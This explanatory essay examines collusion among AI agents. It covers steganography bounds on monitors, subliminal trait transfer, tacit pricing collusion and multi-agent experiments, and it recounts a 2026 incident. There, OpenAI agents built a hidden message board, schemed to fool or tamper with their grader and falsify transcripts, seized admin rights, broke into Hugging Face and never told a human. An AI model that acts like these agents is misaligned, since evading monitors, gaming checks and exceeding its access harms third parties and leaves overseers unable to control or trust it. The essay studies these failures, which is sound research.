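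This simple version assumes that the overseer never catches secret collusion, but Cachin's bound makes it possible to relax that assumption. If the monitor has hit rate H and false-alarm rate F, and every agent it flags receives the penalty of 20, a colluding agent can expect 14 − 20H and an honest one 10 − 20F. Collusion is the better choice whenever H − F is less than 0.2. For a single message with ε = 0.02, H − F cannot exceed 0.1, so no monitor that relies on the text alone can deter collusion with this penalty. A penalty above 40 might, given an ideal detector, but it would also fall on every honest agent flagged by mistake. If the scheme takes 50 messages, H − F could be as large as 0.71, and a good monitor could deter collusion with the original penalty.

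Motwani and colleagues propose several other remedies and find limits to most of them. Overseers can tell agents to stay transparent, but this helps only if the agents obey. Overseers can also train agents not to hide messages, but this becomes intractable when the agents share a large or unknown body of knowledge that they could use to interpret one another's messages. Removing material about steganography from the training data may make a model less capable, and an agent might still learn steganography while running. Restricting agents to an approved list of outside tools looks more practical, partly because it could also remove some overlooked services where agents might leave messages in plain English.

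An overseer can also reword each message before passing it on, so that the exact wording no longer conveys anything. American postal censors did this to telegrams in the Second World War. When one of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", the recipient wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased. But rewording doesn't remove information carried by a message's content. If several suppliers would do equally well, the purchasing agent can still send a signal by choosing a particular one. The overseer could change the supplier too, but it would then be making purchasing decisions without knowing what the firm needs.

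The test results in the 2024 paper are now mainly of historical interest. Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and the more capable ones were generally better at the skills needed for covert communication. Without communicating, two copies of GPT-4 chose the same simple code about 56% of the time and the same complex code about 16% of the time. When an overseer model read their messages, GPT-4 agents coordinated unnoticed in about 26% of trials. GPT-4 could not carry out standard encryption without tools. In a staged case of insider trading, it refused to share confidential company information until it had background knowledge that it believed the overseer lacked. It then shared the information despite instructions not to. The researchers concluded that monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk from the models of the time.

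Schroeder de Witt, a co-author of the 2024 paper, has since become less optimistic. He now argues that nobody can fully solve the problem of confining capable agents in practice, and that designers should also limit the harm agents could do together if some communication got through. He acknowledges that more capable models make better monitors as well as better conspirators, but he expects the conspirators to gain more, because a monitor that finds most channels and narrows the rest may still let through the one bit that matters. In October 2026, OpenAI reported an experiment in which two agents in separate virtual machines exchanged information without conventional network connections or shared writable files, though Pinheiro notes that the physical mechanism was already known.

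There is much less evidence that agents hide messages in ordinary text during real work. They may rarely need to, because they can sometimes find an easier way to communicate, as agents did in May through OpenAI's package service.

### Traits that pass through training data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has no apparent connection with the trait. They called this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

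1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often shares the teacher's preference, and its replies can do more than name the animal. One was "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" When the favourite was wolves, the share of answers that mentioned them rose from 8.9% before training to as much as 50.4% with the student's usual instructions. A person or filter searching the training data for wolves would have found none.

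Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they had been built independently. Their theory explains why a common starting point should help. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and that some training then shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. On any given prompt, the teacher's output changes by roughly Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each weight. The student now learns to imitate the teacher on that prompt. One small step of training with step size η moves its weights by about ηJᵀJδ. The product of this movement with δ is

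δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|²,

which can never be negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, including numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and whatever made the teacher love cats may come along too. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This reasoning applies to a teacher that acquired its preference through training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for teachers that were only told to have a preference. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained on the resulting numbers develops a similar shift. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its numbers, nearly all the effect disappeared. They think the trait fails to pass between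 different models because each represents concepts such as "cat" differently.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common technique that trains only a small add-on to the model. The 50.4% figure for wolves also fell to 12.9% when they left out the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. They warn that a malicious person might use subliminal learning to plant behaviour in a model, but they consider it an unstable channel.

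Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect even when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They found that it can also occur between models with no common base, though much more weakly. They compared the students with others trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. They counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of every comparison student, and measured how large the increase was in those students.

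| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes a large difference. A few unrelated pairs showed large effects, with one student gaining 61 points, so a developer cannot assume that using a different base model eliminates the risk. These models are much smaller than commercial ones, and results on larger models have been mixed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, though it remained far below the teacher's 97.6% accuracy.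 A student built on a different base model gained almost nothing, scoring 9.5% against 9.3% for its comparison model.

Since the training data looks harmless, developers have to look for the trait elsewhere. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired traits from the changes in the student's weights, without needing the data that caused them. Developers can also test the teacher before using its output, but this may not show how much of a trait it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference through invented documents that stated it either at the beginning or at the end. Both groups of teachers were about equally biased, but those that had read the preference at the end passed on substantially more of it.

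## Do AI systems coordinate in experiments when nobody tells them to?

Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road can keep prices high without a hidden channel. Each can see the other's prices, and if each learns that a price cut will provoke another in return, neither has much reason to cut first. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. Long before people worried about AI agents conspiring, economists were testing whether software would learn to do it.

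### How pricing programs learned not to undercut

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market that shows what tempts a firm to undercut a high shared price and what deters it. Four firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Each firm earns 0.08 per period if they all charge the competitive price, about 1.33, and 0.20 if they all charge 2.05, the price a single owner of all four would choose. A firm that undercuts to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34.

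Undercutting therefore earns a firm an extra 0.14, once. If the other firms retaliate by charging the competitive price and the undercutter has to join them, it earns 0.12 less than before in every period until prices recover. One period of retaliation would leave it slightly ahead, but two would leave it worse off than if it hadn't undercut. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the sellers may just be bad at setting prices, so economists also look for this threat of punishment.

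Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover the threat by themselves. They put two programs in a similar market with 15 possible prices. The programs could not communicate and knew nothing about the market beforehand. They used *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each situation. Here the situation, s, was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After charging a price a and earning a profit π, a program updated one entry:

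new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α[π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α controls how quickly new experience replaces old. The last term is the table's highest value for any price a′ in the next situation, s′, multiplied by δ, the weight on future profits, which was 0.95. This term lets a program learn that a profitable price cut leads to lower profits afterwards.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

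Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across the range of learning settings they tried, the average Δ was between 70% and 90%.

They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The program forced to cut first was worse off more than 95% of the time, typically losing 3% to 4% of its discounted profits.

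Programs that could not use such a threat colluded less. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, Δ fell to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices also made only modest extra profits. Adding competitors weakened the collusion but did not end it, with Δ falling from 85% for two firms to 64% for three and 56% for four.

The programs learned very slowly. At mid-range settings, they took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Lee also describes a dispute about what the programs had learned. Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, showed that prices can look collusive because the programs have not explored enough alternatives. Asker and colleagues found that the outcome depends on the program's design, particularly on whether it learns from what it would have earned at other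 prices. The retaliation is Calvano and colleagues' best answer to the first objection, because too little exploration would not obviously explain why a program would retaliate against a rival and then stop. It does not answer the second objection, and a different kind of program might well have competed.

### Language models get there faster

Language models don't need that long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 the same pricing job in a market with two firms. In each of 300 periods, the model received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. The researchers did not suggest colluding or tell the model that its competitor was also an AI.

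Prices consistently settled above the competitive level, but how far above depended on the wording of the instructions. One version repeated that profit was the goal, while the other mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Over 21 runs of each, the first version led to substantially higher prices, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could therefore push a market towards collusion with an instruction that is unlikely to raise legal objections.

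The models' notes give some idea of why. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, they rewound the simulations to an early period, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model continue. The model then set substantially higher prices.

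Reading everything the models wrote would not have helped an investigator much. Fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars, and those sentences expressed a concern any sensible manager might have. Competition law generally requires an agreement, and there was none to find. Calvano and colleagues had already pointed out that a policy aimed at explicit agreements would miss this kind of collusion.

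In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for firms that use different pricing agents. Lee studied such mixtures in more detail, using the cheapest model from each of four developers with reasoning set as low as possible. When all four firms ran the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none, but only because its prices drifted above the monopoly level.

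These results give limited support to Drexler's argument that diversity makes collusion harder. The mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. Only the market with one model from each company was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than the uniform markets of the models they contained. Claude and DeepSeek priced a few cents below Gemini and gained more from this than it did. A regulator who punished only the firm that led prices up would therefore miss the firms that profited most.

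Telling the models not to collude may not help either. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) studied firms that choose how much to produce. Earlier language-model agents in this setting had divided a market between them without exchanging messages. According to Lee, prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but enforcement from outside the models did. *Institutional AI* also describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers, without any agreement, separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents and left customers worse off.

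### What changes when agents have company

The pricing agents had an instruction that rewarded coordination, but agents in an experiment that the AI Alignment Foundation reported in November 2026 had to break an instruction to coordinate. They had to keep an access token, a string that works like a password, secret while they worked on a task, and they could ask for help on a message board. They posted the token in 2% of 43 runs on an ordinary help board and in 15% of 181 runs on a board where other AIs asked for something in return for help.

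The first figure represents one run with a leak and the second about 27, so the comparison depends heavily on a small control group. If 28 leaks were spread at random across the 224 runs, the ordinary board would have one or none about 1.5% of the time. The type of board therefore probably did affect leaks, provided the runs were otherwise comparable, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With one leak in 43 runs, the true rate on the ordinary board could plausibly be as high as 12%.

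The agents in *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* (Udinmwen, 2026) ran on cheap coding models, so stronger models might behave differently. Udinmwen reports that agents ran untrusted scripts twice as often when they faced replacement if they failed. The common factor may be pressure to finish a task, and other agents may be only one source of that pressure. Posting a token on a message board is also a poor way to hide something from an overseer. These agents seem to have been careless with a secret to get help.

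A study at the University of Southern California (USC) was more directly about coordination. Luca Luceri, Jinyi Ye and their colleagues simulated a social network similar to X with 50 AI agents. Ten were "influence operators" whose job was to promote a fictitious candidate and spread a campaign hashtag, and the other 40 were ordinary users. The researchers compared three conditions:

1. The operators knew only the goal of the campaign.
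2. They also knew which other accounts were on their team.
3. They also held regular strategy sessions and voted on a plan.

Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that agents were almost as effective when they knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. The agents reposted one another's messages, converged on the same talking points and reused content that had done well. One explained that it wanted to repost a message because several teammates had already engaged with it. The results were similar with 500 agents.

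The full headline adds "Without Human Direction", which is true only of the tactics. People chose the candidate, set the goal and, in the second and third conditions, told the agents who their allies were, so the study is not evidence that agents would start a campaign themselves. It is good evidence that a propagandist could have AI agents run a campaign, and that banning strategy meetings between the agents would achieve little.

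Google DeepMind researchers set 100 agents to work on mathematics problems, and some learned to cheat, which nobody had assigned them to do. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that the cheating suddenly spread through the group, while other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. This is mixed evidence on whether agents would help one another, because both the cheating and the opposition to it spread from agent to agent without any human encouragement. An overseer might have learned of the problem sooner if the agents that objected had had someone to report it to.

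Agents can also coordinate when they have been told to keep information confidential. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that frontier agents can sometimes pass on information they have instructions to withhold, even when a monitor reads every message.

### Was the agents' slang secret?

Of these experiments, Emergence's simulated towns come closest to leaving agents to themselves. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) explain that they built the platform because most tests of agents are like exams lasting minutes or hours, while some behaviour may take weeks to appear. In the study Emergence published in September 2026, eight groups of agents each developed their own expressions, though the researchers did not reward them for it.

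*AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that up to half of the messages in some of the towns were indecipherable, which is a serious problem for anyone supervising the agents. The headline also implies that the agents intended to exclude humans. Baronchelli, who has spent two decades studying how groups form conventions, points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that the study has not shown the agents were deliberately hiding their conversations or had invented an entirely new language. Some of the messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything.

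The expressions that people have interpreted give little evidence of a conspiracy. "Cold hands" meant independent reviewers. Tech Times UK reports that one agent praised a paper that "ate three cold hands" and became more honest each time, which appears to mean that three reviewers had checked it. "Name-first" was a compliment for an agent that put its name to its statements, and a "forge-smith" made tools for others. Agents that wanted to escape scrutiny would have little need for so many approving words for it. The phrases that nobody has deciphered could be different.

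Researchers could test for secrecy by varying whether the agents think people are reading their messages. If the agents used the slang only when they thought people were reading, it would look like concealment. If they used it in both cases and explained their terms when asked, it would look like ordinary jargon.

Earlier research suggests we should expect ordinary jargon. In 2006, Baronchelli and his colleagues published a model of the *naming game*, in which simple agents meet, propose names for an object and learn from each encounter. The agents can settle on a single name even though none of them leads the group or sees all of it. Baronchelli and Damon Centola later observed the same process in people, who earned a reward when they and a partner chose the same name for a face.

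In 2025, he and other researchers repeated the exercise with language models, and shared names emerged again. They also found that a group could develop a bias that its members did not have individually. A small, committed minority could shift the whole group towards a new name, according to *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*, from City St George's. Agents that talk to each other repeatedly and remember what was said will probably develop some slang, even if they have nothing to hide.

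Emergence ran each of its eight worlds only once, so its results don't show how often obscure language becomes as dense as it did in the towns. A second run with the same model might produce a different amount.

### Three false alarms

Stories about AI systems inventing secret languages appeared before there was evidence that any had done so. In 2017, Facebook's researchers trained two chatbots to bargain over items such as books, hats and balls. The bots practised against each other and were rewarded for getting a good deal but not for writing normal English, so their English decayed into repetitive fragments. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) is typical of the coverage, and some outlets wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the bots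 down in alarm.

In February 2025, two developers at a hackathon built Gibberlink, a demonstration in which two AI voice assistants are programmed to switch from English to chirps when they detect that they are both AIs. A widely shared video shows them doing this during a phone call about a hotel booking, and many viewers mistook the switch for spontaneous behaviour. The chirps used a publicly available method for sending data as sound, and the video displayed the text of the conversation during the call.

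Posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, are weak evidence of covert coordination, although many of its users really were agents. Posts about escaping human control and creating private languages spread widely, and Radio Ecoshock played clips from a programme called "AI Bots Plot Human Downfall On Moltbook Social Media Site". The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way of checking whether a poster was an AI. A person could have written any given post, or told an agent to write it. An agent that wrote one unprompted might have been imitating the science fiction in its training data, and any plan it posted openly would not have been secret, because anybody could read the site.

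### From simulations to deployed systems

Pricing is the only area here with field evidence as well as experiments. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues (2024) of German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, because it requires at least two participants. But the researchers could not force one station to cut its price and watch the other's software respond, as Calvano and colleagues did in their simulation, and firms rarely disclose how their software works. The simulations offer a plausible mechanism for the higher margins, but the field study does not confirm it.

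The experiments on messages and teamwork have no such counterpart, and their percentages are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in real use. The 15% leak rate applies to agents that have already found a board where other AIs request something in return. At that rate, 100,000 deployed agents would produce 15 leaks if only one in a thousand came across such a board, and 15,000 if a company gave all of them access to one. A company could find out which of these situations it is in by checking what its agents can reach.

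Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large groups. Baronchelli describes recent work in which changing the number of agents could strengthen a bias, create one, or reverse the preference agents showed individually. Emergence's towns had ten agents each, while about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face incident. A company that tests a model alone, or in a group of ten, could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk from a thousand copies.

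Experiments can test whether peers make an agent behave worse, which is hard to determine from even the best-documented incident. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident reasoned that they should continue the attack because their peers had already begun it, which suggests that peers had this effect. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade or have wanted an excuse. A researcher can separate these explanations by randomly choosing which agents see their peers' messages, whereas an investigator who arrives after an incident can study only the agents that happened to find the board.

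## What happened when OpenAI's agents found one another in 2026?

The Hugging Face incident started on 12 May 2026, two months before the break-in, when an OpenAI model in training could not reach a protein database file it needed for a task. It guessed that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, so it left a note in the internal service from which OpenAI's agents download software packages. The note asked any reader to "upload if found!", although the agent judged in its reasoning that a reply was unlikely.

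According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents shared a login for this service, so they could leave notes without breaking into anything. By the next day, other agents exploring the service had begun to find these notes, and over the following weeks they added more. The notes became a message board where agents exchanged requests, files and ways to get internet access, which OpenAI had turned off for many of their tasks. On 26 June, some agents gained administrator rights over the package service.

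On 4 July, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security staff revoked the agents' access and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. The people leading the response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had a new board.

### A test that many agents could not pass

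The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives software with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a *flag*, a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block hacking and let some of its tens of thousands of agents run for days.

Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks. Those tasks were 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Relative to their numbers, the unsolved tasks came up far more often than the other 700:

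(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that at least one model had solved.

Many of these tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and colleagues cite ExploitGym's estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, but there were only 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had already been finding correct flags for some of these tasks by other routes.

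An agent with an impossible task could have reported the problem and stopped, but OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could also use with more safeguards. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

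The agent that started the main board later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had worked out that the flaw it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag, because the program threw away the relevant output. It had also noticed that many other agents were using the same package service, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one newcomer wrote in its reasoning. PHASEONE10841 didn't know that other agents from the same test had already set up a smaller board that afternoon.

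By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main board, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

### A check that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, one agent solved the easier half of the group's problem by suggesting a way to work out the flag for any task without exploiting anything. Another agent later confirmed that the method worked. The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scorer checked only whether the flag was correct.

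But the agents thought the scorer also checked how they had obtained the flag. They had some reason to think so, because their instructions said that any approach except the intended one would fail. Agents that had reached the internet had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, which sets out the same two conditions. They concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts. An agent that had already seen its flag by an illegitimate route called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared and disqualify it.

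So the agents looked for a method that would satisfy this imagined scorer on every task. Some tried to swap the programs they had been told to attack for easier ones. Others tried to learn how the scoring worked or to interfere with it, and a third group worked on falsifying their own transcripts. These projects accounted for most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of them.

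OpenAI calls this a "failed metagame" because the agents reasoned wrongly about how they would be graded. Many kept working on the break-in days after they had found the correct flag, which did not improve their scores. As in Højmark and colleagues' experiments, a belief about the grader changed what the models did, but here the belief was false, and acting on it did far more damage than submitting the flags would have.

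### One busy organiser among many

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger reasoning budget. PHASEONE10841, whose budget was running down, passed its notes to the newcomer. The newcomer reasoned that it should delegate the work and "not own everything", and it became the board's main coordinator.

The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often divided them up and passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received an assignment that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

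The agents were less neatly organized than the "sprawling hierarchy" with a new boss described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. While the coordinator was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and other agents sent the rest. Its share fell from roughly 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July, when different agents took the lead in attacking Hugging Face.

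The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to approve an action or VETO to block one, and shared files had owners. Some agents set up personal mailboxes, and at least two seem to have had the idea independently. The first mailbox never received a message, but the second caught on. Agents began signing important messages cryptographically on 13 July, after one had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered something it had not intended. Nineteen agents sent 429 signed messages that day, though at least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

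These rules sometimes worked well. When a shared file disappeared and its owner stopped responding, a teammate had a backup copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was allowed to replace the file. It announced a countdown and uploaded its copy when no one vetoed the plan. The owner later returned and thanked it. But another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan before going ahead, and several agents found that others had overwritten their work. During the break-in, one agent complained that a peer's programs were blocking its queue and that "they ignored our pause requests."

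Despite this organisation, the agents had not found a general way past the imagined scorer by 13 July. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its task. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had little budget left. One volunteer announced it would try to force its sandbox to restart and report back, but never posted again. Within ten minutes or so, other agents were warning others on the board not to repeat the test.

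Agents that seek a high score should help one another when they lose nothing by it, but these volunteers seem to have given something up. How much they gave up depends on how likely they thought they were to succeed. One agent believed it had been poisoned and expected to fail anyway. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it reasoned. "Sacrifice rational." But it still had a very large budget, and it had hesitated until other agents urged it to go ahead. When another agent tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, a peer pressed it to keep its promise because the results would "save hundreds". It appears to have agreed, partly for reasons of "continuity and fairness".

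An agent could behave this way while caring only a little about others. Suppose it believes that it has a 2% chance of passing and that volunteering for an experiment would forfeit that chance but raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others gain 3 in total. The experiment is worth it if the agent values another agent's pass at least 0.7% as much as its own (0.02/3). The sacrifices are therefore weak evidence that the agents were deeply loyal to the group.

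At least one agent put its own task first. It had proposed a way to gather information about the scorer after an agent submitted its answer, and other agents had adopted the idea. It estimated that its own, more ambitious version had a more than 10% chance of spoiling its result, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

Still, the agents helped one another more than self-interest would suggest. They usually shared discoveries without asking for anything in return, and Wijk and colleagues saw few explicit trades and no sign of agents trying to free-ride. This may be because OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate. The agents may have treated requests on the board much like instructions from legitimate teammates.

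### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset there with records of other agents' attempts at a similar test. Access was restricted, so it asked on the board whether anyone had a login. The next morning, another agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. OpenAI puts the number of credentials at 14.

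Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers disclose private data. After a second agent reproduced the result, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on a server, and by then roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about Hugging Face.

About 700 of the board's 1,200 agents (58%) took part in the attack at some point. Wijk and colleagues also followed 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack grew. The share of them taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July. All 533 had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so the group excludes agents that looked at the board and quickly left. Some that joined the attack may have taken part only briefly. The rise in participation shows how readily established members followed one another, and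 it probably overstates how likely an agent seeing the board for the first time would be to join.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one server to controlling parts of several Hugging Face computing clusters. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 servers in all, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

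At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but they do not know what it was. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents used the access the group had already gained to collect more credentials that afternoon and copy private source code shortly after midnight. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. One agent mistook the resulting errors for signs of an overloaded server and decided to wait.

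Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the break-in through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through security data for unusual activity. It then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible.

### What the agents said they wanted

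Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when new arrivals peaked. An agent could express several motives.

| Motive expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
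| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares published accounts of the incident and finds that they emphasise different motives. Hugging Face's forensic investigation inferred that an agent was looking for the test's solutions, whereas the outside investigators concluded that agents mostly wanted to learn about the scorer so that they could trick it. The table suggests that the accounts disagree less than they seem to. If 97 agents expressed the first motive and 89 the second, at least 86 expressed both. A record of someone else's successful attempt might be useful for either purpose. When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, it chose learning about the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or other agents' records for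 about 30%.

The table also helps answer whether the agents' peers led them astray. Only 21 agents mentioned helping the group, and only 25 mentioned an assignment. Most seem to have joined because they thought the attack would be useful, although they got that idea from the board. Many had no clear account of how it would help them and hoped to find something interesting.

These counts are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced them, and the investigators had little time to check them. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents look better than they were.

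### Agents that refused or objected

Agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few declined to take part. One looked at what the others were doing and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another used its stolen access to explore Hugging Face's systems but would not restart or delete anything because it thought the ethical risk was too great.

The agents also used the board to block at least one plan. One agent had gained access to an email account and wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset for permission to use the data. It suspected that this would count as manipulating a real person, so it asked the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the email, and the first complied. Both showed this restraint while using a computer that the group had broken into.

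More often, an agent noted the problem and carried on. "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue," one reasoned. OpenAI describes another that paused because it did not think it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. A peer, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The agent took this as permission, writing to itself, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and went ahead.

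None of the agents told a human. The outside investigators found between three and six that considered it but dropped the idea, because reporting was not their task or because they saw no easy way to do it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a later reproduction of the incident in a test environment, found that agents rarely raised ethical concerns while working but, when asked afterwards, admitted that they had cheated and that it was wrong.

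### The agents inside OpenAI

The agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own systems, and they continued after Hugging Face shut them out. On 13 July, they regained administrator rights over the package service. On 19 July, they took full control of a cluster of research computers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

One group of agents that day ran on a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra. These agents found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service and used them to become administrators again. This would have worked even if the earlier agents were no longer running and had never intended to help. Stopping a group of agents may therefore leave its discoveries available to the next group, even one that uses another model.

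OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual use of the package service's credentials shortly after noon UTC on 19 July. They began stopping the test runs at 17:37. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents had obtained a flag at 17:34 by solving the challenge they had been set.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere on the internet. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in. OpenAI shut 311 sections of the package service that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

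### Where the habit came from

OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, where they exchange messages through an official tool. Training rewards this because it improves the result. OpenAI believes the models generalised this behaviour to tasks where they did not have the tool and were supposed to work alone.

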